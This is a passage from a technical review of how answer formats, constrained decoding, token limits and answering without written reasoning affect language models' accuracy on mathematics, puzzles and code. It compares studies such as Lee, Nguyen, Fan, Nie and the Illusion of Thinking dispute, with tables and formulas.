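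Asking for a format often shortens a model's answer. In roughly 110,000 pairs of answers, the structured answer was shorter than the free-form one 71% of the time, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Formatting was most likely to turn a correct answer into a wrong one when it made the output much shorter or much longer. This is consistent with models skipping steps when they write inside a template, but does not prove it, because harder questions may also produce larger differences in length.

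Quality also fell in open-ended writing, where Qwen3-32B scored 6.8 points lower on a 100-point scale when it wrote in LaTeX. A model judged the texts, and the markup itself might have lowered the scores. Lee and colleagues therefore removed the markup and had the plain prose judged again, but the loss did not shrink.

### The same prompt under strict marking

The October 2026 study that contains the no-harm proof seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters on mathematics and letter puzzles. They kept the prompt fixed and changed only the mask. The full constraint, which combined the format with some information about valid answers, matched or beat unconstrained decoding in all their main comparisons.

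Much of the improvement came from outputs that software could not parse without the constraint. Gemma-2-9B scored 0% on GSM8K when asked for JSON without a mask and 86.7% with the full constraint. Only 0.2% of its unmasked outputs could be parsed under the test's rules. Lee and colleagues, who marked more leniently, would still have counted a correct answer in an output that could not be parsed.

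To find out where the gains came from, Nguyen and colleagues added the constraints one at a time. A *format constraint* enforced the JSON syntax but accepted any string as the answer. A *validity constraint* also used something known about the task, such as the length of the answer. The following scores are from Last Letter, with the models reasoning freely before a short JSON answer:

| Model | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity |
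|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 50.1% | 63.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |

Enforcing JSON changed almost nothing for three of these models because they already wrote valid JSON. Requiring four letters helped all of them. An evaluator can give a hint like this for a letter puzzle but usually not for an open question.

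The same experiments show accuracy losses from formatting as large as any in Lee and colleagues' study. When Llama-3-8B had to put its reasoning inside the JSON object, it scored 2.0% on Last Letter even with the full constraint, compared with 71.0% when it reasoned first. SmolLM3-3B's scores were 0.2% and 63.4%, respectively. The gaps were smaller for newer models, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better with its reasoning inside the JSON. Both studies attribute such gaps mainly to the prompt. Their main findings differ because one compares JSON with free text, while the other compares masked JSON with unmasked JSON.

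The two studies' results still differ on the effect of the mask alone, which lowered scores by 1.6 points in one study and did not lower them in the other. The way answers were marked explains part of the difference. If a mask repairs ten unreadable answers and spoils two correct ones, strict marking may show a gain of eight and lenient marking a loss of two. The models, tasks and grammars also differed, so the two results do not contradict each other.

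Nguyen and colleagues then constrained the reasoning itself by forcing every answer to begin with "Let's think step by step". This generally improved mathematics scores, but Qwen3.5-4B lost 6.6 points on problems from AIME 2026, a demanding mathematics competition. In a small test on film reviews, they asked models to reply "Positive" or "Negative" but blocked both words, leaving ten substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Qwen3-4B's score fell from 92.6% to 83.4%. A mask that allowed only the two requested words left its score unchanged.

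### Heavy schemas and small token budgets

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) argues that a format does harm when a model has little capacity to spare. The main experiment used 100 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection. The basic prompt had 82 characters and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The JSON prompt had 1,774 characters and required the model to fill in fields for the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer.

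A longer prompt may itself make the task harder, so Fan added a control that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. Each figure below is an average over three runs.

| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | Heavy JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The detailed instructions account for about 8 points of the loss in each of the two weaker models. Most of the loss appears only when the model has to write JSON. This experiment used no mask, so the result agrees with Lee and colleagues' conclusion that a format can reduce accuracy even when the decoder is unchanged.

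A token limit explains most of the difference between this result for Haiku and Lee and colleagues' table, where the same model gained slightly from structured output. Fan capped responses at 2,048 tokens, and Haiku reached the cap in 49% of its responses under heavy JSON. When he raised the cap to 8,192 tokens, the limit Lee and colleagues had used, Haiku's score rose to 84.0%, 4.7 points below its step-by-step score. Fan's schema was also much heavier than theirs. With a light schema that had one reasoning field and an answer, Haiku scored 90.3%, above the 86.0% it reached without JSON in that batch.

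GPT-4o-mini is better evidence for Fan's explanation. It never reached the token limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%. Its accuracy also fell as the schema grew, from 58.3% with the light version to 47.1% with a medium one and 36.3% with the heavy one. Fan notes that these versions differ in prompt length, number of fields and nesting at once, so the experiment cannot isolate which of them lowers accuracy.

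GPT-4o scored 17.0% with the smallest schema, which included only an answer, and 58.7% with the light schema. Both schemas require valid JSON, and they differ mainly in whether the model has room to write its reasoning. A forced function call, in which the model must reply by filling in a tool's arguments, had a similar effect. GPT-4o-mini scored 10% this way, compared with 60% when it answered step by step, because it sent only the arguments and left out the reasoning.

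"Capacity" is a loose explanation. Sonnet and Haiku had nearly equal scores without JSON, so Fan infers that they differ in spare capacity partly from the length of their solutions. On problems that both solved, Sonnet needed a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. That makes Haiku more likely to run out of tokens, but it does not show that writing brackets uses up an internal resource needed for mathematics. More seriously, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% when Fan repeated the heavy JSON condition, down from 93% in the original batch. He attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, which outsiders cannot check. The claim that strong models cope with heavy formats is therefore less secure than it appears from the table.

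Fan also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7. Its score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on AIME problems and by 4.0 points on GPQA when it answered in JSON. Neither drop is statistically significant alone. The two are significant when pooled, but Fan chose to pool them after seeing the data, and the effect disappears when he includes a third, much harder test. Format may still matter for frontier models on problems near their limits, but this evidence is weak.

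### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If reasoning inside a format causes the trouble, letting the model finish reasoning first should help. Lee and colleagues tested this by using two-pass generation with the six open models. Compared with a single structured answer, it significantly improved results in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened them in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. It also helped with writing, where Qwen3-32B's loss shrank from 6.8 points to 0.5.

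The second call can still introduce errors. Qwen3-8B lost 36.3 points on the logic puzzles when it had to convert finished answers to LaTeX given a grammar but no worked examples. In other cases, the converted answers scored higher than the free ones. The second prompt includes the task, so the model may solve the problem again instead of copying the answer. Corrections like this help in a product, but an evaluator who wants to know what the first response concluded should keep both texts and compare them.

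Thinking mode improved 43 of the 72 combinations and worsened 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points. Part of that gain comes from the extra reasoning rather than the separation, since thinking also raised Qwen3-32B's free-text score on MATH-500 from 84.4% to 93.7%. A fairer test compares free-text and structured answers that both follow a thinking phase. In that comparison, the average difference for Qwen3-32B was about one point or less on each of the three reasoning tasks.

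The reasoning seems to change little when a format is required. Models used a similar number of thinking tokens per question with and without the format, and at most 3% of the sentences in their reasoning mentioned it. However, thinking did not restore the writing scores, and it can lower scores even when no format is required. OLMo-3-7B fell from 69.3% to 51.7% on the free-text logic puzzles when it used thinking mode.

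Fan put both phases into one ordinary response by telling the model to think first and then write JSON. Haiku's score rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%, close to its step-by-step score of 59.6%. GPT-4o reached 58.3%, above its step-by-step score of 53.0%. Fan suggests that the two-phase prompt gave GPT-4o more guidance than the very short step-by-step prompt.

#### Starting the mask late

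Two-pass generation needs a second call. *Thinking Before Constraining*, by Nguyen and colleagues, introduces a method called In-Writing that avoids it. The model writes freely while the software checks for a trigger token. When the model produces the trigger, the software switches on the mask and the model adds a short JSON answer to the same text. This takes 5 to 20 additional tokens.

Accuracy can depend heavily on which token triggers the mask. In one version, either an opening brace or the token that ends a response could start it. Braces are common in mathematical notation, so the mask sometimes cut the reasoning short. Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.9% on GSM8K with this version and 93.4% when only the end token could start the mask. The end token is a safer trigger because the model produces it when it has finished its response.

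In-Writing often beat plain free text by a wide margin, partly because a late mask makes answers easier to extract, so its higher scores don't show that the models reasoned better. On Last Letter, Qwen3-4B scored 32.1% in free text and 62.2% with In-Writing, although the reasoning was identical. The free-text score counted only answers introduced by a prescribed phrase, and the software could read just 53% of them.

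The masked field can also contain a different answer from the one the model reached in its reasoning. In a GSM8K problem about a pension, the reasoning ended with "The final answer is $52,500", but the masked field contained 52. In another problem, the written conclusion was 0 and the field contained 30. Both written conclusions were already wrong, so the changes did not affect the accuracy score. The first case resembles Geng and colleagues' hypothetical example of a blocked comma, although Nguyen and colleagues do not identify the cause.

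#### CRANE and draft-conditioned decoding

Banerjee and colleagues introduced CRANE in 2025, along with a theorem about grammars that leave no room for reasoning. CRANE switches the mask on and off within a response. The model writes freely until it opens double angle brackets, follows the grammar inside them, and writes freely again after closing them. A solution can therefore contain several checked expressions with explanations between them.

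This arrangement suits tasks in which the intermediate expressions must also be valid. However, it depends on the model using the brackets, and only the prompt makes it put the final answer inside them. The grammar can also leave out an operation that the solution needs. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the grammar had no rounding function, which pushed models towards one that cuts off the decimals.

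Nguyen and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems with variables in place of numbers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 33% with CRANE and 59% with In-Writing. The comparison is not fair, because the CRANE scores come from Banerjee and colleagues' own paper, whereas Nguyen and colleagues checked the In-Writing answers by hand and accepted equivalent forms of division and rounding. They had good reason to do so, since some reference answers were faulty, but the 26-point gap reflects the difference in marking as well as the difference in method.

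Draft-conditioned decoding, which Reddy and colleagues proposed in 2026, resembles two-pass generation with a mask on the second pass. The model first writes a draft without constraints, then produces the structured output under the mask, with the draft as part of its input. The formula for masked probabilities suggests why this should help. Once the draft contains "the answer is 8", the model will probably put most of its probability on the valid token `8` when it reaches the answer field. The surviving share $Z_t$ is then close to 1, so the mask barely changes the probabilities.

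Nguyen and colleagues' October experiments support masking the second pass. They had Qwen3-32B extract answers from other models' finished reasoning, with and without a constraint requiring four letters. The constraint raised Last Letter scores from 60.7% to 66.1% for reasoning by Qwen3-1.7B and from 86.8% to 89.9% for reasoning by Qwen3.5-9B. Neither the mask nor the draft guarantees that the final answer agrees with the draft.

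### Accuracy as evidence about reasoning

If accuracy falls when only the mask changes, and the prompt, marking and token limit stay the same, the mask is the likely cause. The drop is then good evidence that the format affected how the model arrived at its answers. If two-pass generation restores the score, the model could evidently solve those problems, and the structured score underestimated its ability. Evaluators who are asking about ability often need no further evidence.

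An unchanged score is much less informative, because gains and losses on different questions can cancel out. In Lee and colleagues' data, about 24% of the answers that were correct in free text became wrong when the prompt requested a format. Free-text accuracy was 61.5%, so these reversals alone would have lowered accuracy by about 15 points. Accuracy fell by only about 4 points on average, so the format also turned many wrong answers into right ones.

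Some of this turnover is due to chance, because Lee and colleagues drew one random answer per question in each condition, and two free runs would also have disagreed on some questions. An evaluator could measure this by repeating the free condition and counting how many answers change. Only the turnover beyond that level would be due to the format.

A correct answer does not show that the accompanying reasoning produced it. A model can guess the right option, and guessing seems to explain part of SmolLM3-3B's gain on GPQA. Its free-text score was 22.9%, below the 25% expected from random choice, and Lee and colleagues attribute its improvement to the format restricting answers to valid options. A model can also score well when it has to fill in the answer field before the reasoning field.

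Reading the outputs can show why accuracy fell. Fan examined 81 problems that models had solved step by step but failed in heavy JSON. In 20 of Haiku's 35 failures the main fault was missing reasoning, while 12 of GPT-4o's 21 failures were arithmetic errors. A drop in accuracy can therefore come from skipped steps in one model and faulty steps in another.

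## Experiments that limit the number of tokens

A hard token cap covers both the reasoning and the answer, so a long reasoning trace can leave no room for the answer. In Fan's test with heavy JSON, raising only the cap increased Claude Haiku's score by about 30 points. Experiments on length are designed to separate this kind of loss from real failures of reasoning.

### When reasoning and answer share a cap

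*The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen models on the same problems with thinking mode on and off, under the same cap on total output. Decoding was greedy, so there was no randomness from sampling. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems and on MATH-500.

| Test | Cap in tokens | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | 87.5% | 18.0% |
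| GSM8K | 512 | 93.1% | 56.9% |
| MATH-500 | 2,048 | 68.4% | 54.8% |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | 68.6% | 71.0% |

With thinking off and a cap of 512 tokens, the model still wrote an average of 152 tokens per GSM8K problem, enough for a short worked solution, so these scores do not measure what it can do without written reasoning. With a cap of 128 tokens, it ran out of tokens and scored only 50.8%.

To find out where the errors came from, Nie and colleagues split the thinking responses into those that finished and those that reached the cap:

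$$\text{Acc}(b)=F(b)\,\alpha_c+\bigl(1-F(b)\bigr)\,\alpha_t$$

$F(b)$ is the share of responses that finish within a cap of $b$ tokens, $\alpha_c$ is the accuracy of the finished responses, and $\alpha_t$ is the accuracy of the truncated ones. On GSM8K with a cap of 512, 37.4% of the responses finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. For the others, a script looked for an answer in the unfinished text and, if it found no marked answer, took the last number. This gave the correct answer 31.8% of the time:

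$$0.374\times 99.0\%+0.626\times 31.8\%=37.0\%+19.9\%=56.9\%$$

The formula only splits an average into two groups, so it has to match the measured score, but it is useful for separating the causes of failure. Of the roughly 568 problems the model got wrong, only about 5 had a finished but incorrect answer. In the other 563 or so, the model ran out of tokens.

The problems the model finished quickly were probably easier, so the 99.0% does not show that it would have solved nearly all the problems with a higher token limit. The 31.8% also depends on the script's rules for recovering answers, without which the overall score drops below 6%. Truncation alone cannot explain a score that low, because 37% of all responses were finished and correct. Only 6.1% of all responses contained a final answer in the form the script recognised, so strict marking must have rejected many finished responses too.

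Thinking becomes worthwhile at what Nie and colleagues call the crossover budget $b^{*}$, where the two modes are equally accurate. Setting the formula equal to the score with thinking off gives the share of responses that must finish:

$$F(b^{*})=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{off}}-\alpha_t}{\alpha_c-\alpha_t}$$

With the GSM8K figures for 512 tokens, this is (93.1 − 31.8) / (99.0 − 31.8), or about 91%. The estimate is rough because all three accuracies change with the cap. In the experiment, thinking caught up at 2,048 tokens on GSM8K and between 2,048 and 4,096 on MATH-500. On five tasks outside mathematics, the crossover ranged from about 512 tokens to more than 2,048. A developer can roughly estimate the effect of a cap with a small pilot. Estimates of accuracy at different caps from samples of 50 GSM8K problems were typically off by 3.5 points.

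Nie and colleagues also conclude that larger models lose more, but the loss hardly changed with size within the Qwen3 or Qwen3.5 series. At 512 tokens, thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 36.2 points and, in a smaller test on 120 problems, Qwen3-32B's by 38.3. It lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score by 77.7 points and Qwen3.5-27B's by 77.1. The larger losses in the newer series are more likely due to its longer traces than to model size.

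Long traces are a problem even on simple tasks. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 14 basic operations, such as adding or sorting lists of numbers. Accuracy fell from 72% to 44% under a limit of 1,024 tokens. Without that limit, Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged 6,781 tokens per problem, compared with 379 for the standard Phi-4.

### Separate budgets for reasoning and answer

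If the shared cap causes the loss, reserving tokens for the answer should recover some of it. Nie and colleagues tested this on MATH-500 with a procedure called IRIS. The model first tries each problem with thinking off. If that response reaches its cap, the model tries again with thinking on. If the second attempt also runs out of tokens, a separate call with thinking off and its own token budget uses the partial trace to write an answer. The comparison method is the same except that it omits this last call.

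Separate budgets raised the score from 55.0% to 67.2% with 2,048 thinking tokens and from 71.8% to 74.0% with 4,096. The gain was smaller at the higher budget because fewer second attempts ran out of tokens (55%, compared with 91% at the lower budget). In a pilot on 106 problems where every thinking trace had hit a limit of 1,024 tokens, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 35.8%.

The model could therefore have done better on many of the original failures with the same reasoning budget. But as in two-pass generation, the model may do further work in the extra call, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the partial trace already contained the solution. A larger answer budget of 512 tokens, with a retry if no answer appeared, raised the 4,096-token score further, to 78.8%. At 2,048 tokens, the original procedure still scored slightly below the 68.4% the model reached with thinking off throughout.

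### Whether unfinished reasoning misleads a model

In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) suggest that incomplete reasoning can do harm. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on competition mathematics. For each model and style of reasoning, they measured how many tokens the model used without a limit, then set caps at 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of that number.

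With its output limited to half the usual length, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of AIME problems using a chain of thought and 53% when prompted to answer directly. At 30% of the usual length, the scores were 7% and 47%. At 10%, Gemini 3 Flash scored 17% with a chain of thought and 67% without one. The limits had little effect on Grok 4.1, which solved 83% with a chain of thought at 10% of the usual length and 97% at 70%.

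Su and colleagues propose that truncating a chain leaves a model in an inconsistent state that leads to wrong answers. A simpler explanation is that many truncated responses contained no answer. Su and colleagues do not report how many lacked one, and they describe no step that makes a model answer after the cut. Nie and colleagues' results favour the simpler explanation, at least for Qwen3-8B. On MATH-500 with 2,048 thinking tokens, the model scored 13.4 points lower when its reasoning and answer shared a budget than when thinking was off. Using an extra call to give the answer its own budget reduced the gap to 1.2 points. The call should not have helped so much if the partial traces had badly impaired the model's answers.

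The differences between models also need checking. All the AIME percentages fit a set of 30 problems, so 53% and 17% probably mean 16 and 5 correct answers. Su and colleagues don't explain Grok's robustness. Before attributing that robustness to better reasoning, an evaluator would have to confirm that each provider's cap applies to hidden reasoning in the same way.

Gemini scored 43% and 47% when it reasoned in code at 30% and 50% of its usual length, but 0% at both lengths when it reasoned in natural-language comments. Su and colleagues suspect that a program's purpose is still clear when the program is unfinished. However, they got the answers by running the code, and a program that breaks off in the middle usually will not run, so the successful programs were probably complete.

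### Clipping a model and training it to be brief

A developer can shorten a model's reasoning by truncating its traces or by training it to write shorter ones. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses a simple training reward of 1 for a correct response within a length threshold and 0 for everything else. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) train more selectively, teaching the model to write less of the parts of a trace where it is least confident, which they treat as redundant. The table compares two versions of their training with hard truncation of the original Qwen3-4B. Results are averaged over four mathematics tests.

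| Version of Qwen3-4B | Tokens per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,132 on average | 62.4% |
| Original, clipped | at most 2,048 | 31.9% |
| Trained, first version | 1,886 on average | 61.0% |
| Trained, second version | 2,026 on average | 62.3% |

Clipping halved the accuracy, while training preserved nearly all of it at a similar length. But the clipped model could use at most 2,048 tokens on each problem, whereas the trained models averaged about that many and could use up to 8,192, so they could use fewer on easy problems and more on hard ones. Under an equal limit, the advantage of training would therefore be smaller than 30 points.

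*Concise-9B* (2026) makes a closer comparison between Qwen3.5-9B and a version trained for brevity. On 1,276 hard problems, the trained model used 10,753 thinking tokens on average and the original 16,057. The researchers then took the original's answer at the exact length where the trained model had stopped on the same problem:

| Model and length | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original at its own length | 934 |
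| Original at the trained model's length | 866 |
| Trained model | 930 |

The trained model solved 64 more problems than the original did at the same lengths, so it had learned to reach some answers earlier as well as when to stop. Clipping also lowered the score much less here, by 68 problems or about 5 points, because each problem had its own limit and the original model gave an answer at the cut. But the trained model's brevity hurt it on problems that needed very long reasoning. When traces could continue to 80,000 tokens, it solved 25 fewer of the hard problems than the original.

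Training also helped only a little in an earlier experiment that let the model answer after its reasoning was cut off. In *BudgetThinker* (2025), Wen, Wu and colleagues trained models with special tokens that mark how much of the token budget remains. They compared these with the original models under budget forcing, with 50 extra tokens for the answer. Training added 4.2 points on average across MATH-500 and another mathematics test. On AIME 2024, it added 1.5 points for the smaller model at 2,000 tokens and made almost no difference at 10,000.

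*Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training models to remain accurate when their reasoning is cut off at an arbitrary point. If a model trained this way answers correctly from half a trace, the training may explain why, so the result is weak evidence that the original model did not need the other half.

### Reasoning overflow in code generation

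Programs can be long, so a model that writes code needs more tokens for its answer than one that returns a number. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters a generous limit of 32,000 tokens per task. They counted an overflow when a model reached this limit while still reasoning and so had written no answer.

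Overflow was rare on short functions, with exceptions such as OpenReason-7B, which overflowed on 27.7% of these tasks. On harder programming problems, several models overflowed more than half the time. Some models also overflowed often when they had to work out a function's input from its output, even though the answer was short, so long answers were not the only cause. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones overflowed less often, and the 32-billion-parameter version almost never overflowed on the easier tests.

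A larger cap would probably not have helped in most cases. Twist and colleagues found repetitive loops in 94% of the overflowing responses. They counted a loop only if the text repeated at least three times over at least 2,000 characters. Of the responses that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still produced an answer, 99% had no such loop. The researchers acknowledge that greedy decoding may have influenced these rates, because other sampling settings can change how often a model loops.

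Switching reasoning off prevents overflow but also removes the benefits of reasoning. Qwen3-32B scored 25 points higher with reasoning than without it on one set of competitive programming problems and 30 points higher on another. Models that overflowed often sometimes did as well or better with reasoning off, simply because they then wrote some code.

#### Asking for a budget and enforcing one

Twist and colleagues also added an instruction to use no more than 8,000 reasoning tokens. The instruction had a substantial effect only on OLMo3-7B, whose share of traces beyond 8,000 tokens fell from 36% to 22%. Most other models changed much less, and OpenReason-7B exceeded the limit more often. Wen and colleagues likewise found that their original model, which had not been trained on budgets, followed stated limits poorly.

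Other instructions had mixed effects. Asking Qwen3-8B to consider a few key aspects of the task, instead of reasoning step by step, cut its average overflow from 21.4% to 3.6% with similar accuracy. The same instruction and a general request to be concise both lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 17 to 19 points, although that model had little overflow to prevent.

Budget forcing gave Twist and colleagues more direct control, and they tried limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens. CodeReason-7B gained almost 20 points at its best limit, while OpenReason-7B did best with no reasoning. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose each model's best limit after seeing the scores, but they confirm that overflow had prevented some of the models from producing programs they could write.

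### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported a failure that critics soon blamed on output length. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size could be varied. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves, and the models had to write out every move.

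Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles of increasing size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. On each type of puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. The models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near that size their reasoning became shorter, with most of their tokens unused. The researchers interpreted this as a limit of the models' reasoning.

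Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment had mostly measured output limits. The corrected version assumes about 10 tokens per move, and the following table uses that figure. The last column gives the probability that a model writes the whole list without an error if it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them.

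| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Probability of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0% |

Lawsen was right that a complete list of moves for 13 or more disks does not fit into 64,000 tokens, so failures there don't measure reasoning. Lawsen also pointed out that another puzzle, River Crossing, has no solution for six or more pairs of people with a boat that holds three. The models had scored zero on these impossible puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs.

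The token limit does not explain the failures on smaller Hanoi puzzles. Most models collapsed before nine disks, and listing the moves for eight disks takes only about 4% of the available tokens. In the first version, Lawsen estimated that the largest puzzle that fits within the limit has six or seven disks, assuming that models repeat the whole list of moves at each step. After commenters objected that models do not do this, Lawsen raised the estimate to 12 or 13 disks and conceded that the collapse comes much earlier.

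The corrected reply instead argues that models choose to abbreviate long answers. It quotes an output in which a model described the pattern and stopped "to avoid making this too long". This shows that models sometimes abbreviate, but not how often. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the models' first errors came well before the token limit. A wrong move that a model wrote out is a mistake even if the model would later have cut the list short.

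Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks and reported very high accuracy, but with too few trials for a firm estimate. The models could evidently express the procedure as code, but they may have reproduced a memorized program, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. Writing the program is also a different task from carrying out 32,767 moves without an error. When one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong, even a small, constant error rate can look like a sudden collapse, as the last column of the table shows. A constant error rate would not explain why the models' reasoning became shorter near the collapse.

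*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, a later paper (2025) on the Tower of Hanoi, allowed 30,000 tokens, found no truncated responses, and concluded that token limits were not the main constraint. The lack of truncation is evidence against Lawsen's original explanation but not against the revised one, because a model that abbreviates its answer also stops below the cap.

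The number of moves is also a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is. In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that a model needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy at sorting lists of 80 numbers than at some problems that are much harder in theory. They attribute this to sorting's long answers, which leave more room for errors. Likewise, the Hanoi failures below 13 disks are good evidence that the 2025 models could not reliably write out long procedures, but weak evidence that they could not reason about the puzzle.

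### Telling a truncated answer from a wrong one

An evaluator should first record why each response ended and whether it contains a complete answer, because a response can be incomplete without reaching the token limit. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes versions of Olmo-3-7B that sometimes ended a response before closing their reasoning. With one training method, 78.9% of the responses on GSM8K were incomplete, although none had reached the limit. A higher limit cannot fix these responses, and the partial reasoning in them may still be sound.

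If individual records are missing, average lengths can show that responses reached the token limit. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison of models, Kimi K2 scored 0% on AIME with an average of 2,048 tokens per response. That number was evidently the cap, so every response must have reached it. The small models that Zeng and colleagues trained had a cap of 8,192 tokens, so their higher scores do not show that they are better at mathematics than Kimi K2.

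Unfinished responses need their own category because two methods may reach the token cap at different rates. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) compares two training methods. The researchers had planned to use a cap that let 90% of the reasoning traces finish, but no setting met this target. On one test, 41.9% of traces reached the cap with one method and 35.5% with the other. The paper therefore presents the results only as a description, since the effects of answer quality and truncation could not be separated.

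Continuing the unfinished traces under a higher cap can then show how the limit affected the results. If a trace reaches a correct answer, the cap caused the failure, whereas a wrong answer means the cap had hidden the model's error. A trace that repeats itself will probably never finish, and it would be misleading either to count it as a wrong answer or to assume that it was about to succeed. The evaluator can also force an answer from the partial trace, but should report that result separately, because it measures what the model can do with incomplete reasoning.

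An abbreviated answer is harder to detect because the model stops on its own, well below the cap. For a task with checkable steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi, the evaluator can look for an illegal move. If there is one, the model made an error before it stopped. If every written move is legal and leads towards the goal, the answer is incomplete, and the test does not show whether the model could have finished.

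## Tests of answering with no written reasoning

The strictest token limit leaves room only for the answer. The model must then do all the computation behind the answer internally, in a single forward pass if the answer is one token. Complexity theory puts an upper limit on what can be computed this way, and experiments show how much of that current models can do.

### The circuit class TC⁰

Theorists describe the limit with circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. The depth of a circuit is its longest chain of gates from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input is. The circuits can grow wider with the input, within limits, and they include majority gates, which make counting easy. Many gates can work in parallel, but a long computation in which each step needs the previous result may not fit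 within the fixed depth.

Current language models are transformers, which process a prompt in layers. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of information from earlier positions and processes the result. A circuit of fixed depth can imitate one layer, and the number of layers is the same for every prompt, so a longer prompt makes the computation wider but not deeper. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2023 proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that one forward pass therefore stays within TC⁰. That proof assumes limited numerical precision, but *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for precision far higher than models use in practice.

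*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) extends the limit to grammars that permit only final answers. If the list of possible answers is finite, the longest has a fixed number of tokens, so the model gets at most that fixed number of forward passes. Running a fixed-depth circuit a fixed number of times gives another fixed-depth circuit, so the procedure stays within TC⁰.

Banerjee and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a route leads from *s* to *t* on a map of one-way streets, under a grammar that permits only 0 or 1 as output. This problem is among the hardest in a class called NL, so no model could solve it for maps of every size under this grammar unless TC⁰ and NL were equal, which theorists doubt. But for any algorithm, some transformer can carry it out by writing down its steps. The researchers therefore add a grammar rule that allows reasoning text before the answer,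 which removes the limit.

Their theorem applies because the model has no room to reason, not because its output is masked. It also covers a model that chooses to answer with one letter, but not one that finishes reasoning before masking starts. In theory, the room for reasoning also has to grow with the problem. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer stays within TC⁰ if its chain of thought grows only logarithmically with input length. A schema that caps its reasoning field at a fixed number of words therefore does not remove the limit.

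### What the limit leaves open

The theorem concerns a single method that must work for inputs of every length, so it does not rule out a model with enough layers solving every map with 20 junctions. Many useful problems also lie inside TC⁰, including multiplying two numbers of any length. A model that gets 17 × 24 wrong without written steps fails because its training has not produced a reliable way to multiply in one pass, not because it has reached this limit. Even for a problem outside TC⁰, a shallow method may work on most inputs and fail only on rare ones.

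He and colleagues therefore use a task that is hard on average. An object can take 60 orientations, and the model has to work out its final orientation after a list of rotations. The order of the rotations matters, so counting them is not enough. On long lists, no shallow circuit can do noticeably better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. This relies on the common but unproven assumption that the problem is outside TC⁰.

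Small four-layer transformers solved lists of up to 128 rotations when they wrote down each intermediate result. When meaningless tokens replaced these results, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60. Models trained to answer without writing intermediate results could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

The theoretical limit set by a model's number of layers is a poor guide to what that model can do. He and colleagues described the same problem in words to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Without written reasoning, none scored above 3%, even on lists of four rotations. The largest reached 62% on those lists when it wrote out its full reasoning. Small models without written reasoning reached only 25% on a related problem that a shallow circuit can solve perfectly, because training did not find the right method.

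Nobody knows the corresponding limit for ordinary mathematics tests. When He and colleagues replaced finished reasoning with filler and forced an answer, four open models still solved between 13% and 33% of MATH-500. The researchers treat these problems as needing no step-by-step computation, although the models may have memorized some of the answers. On AIME 2024, the same replacement lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 percentage points.

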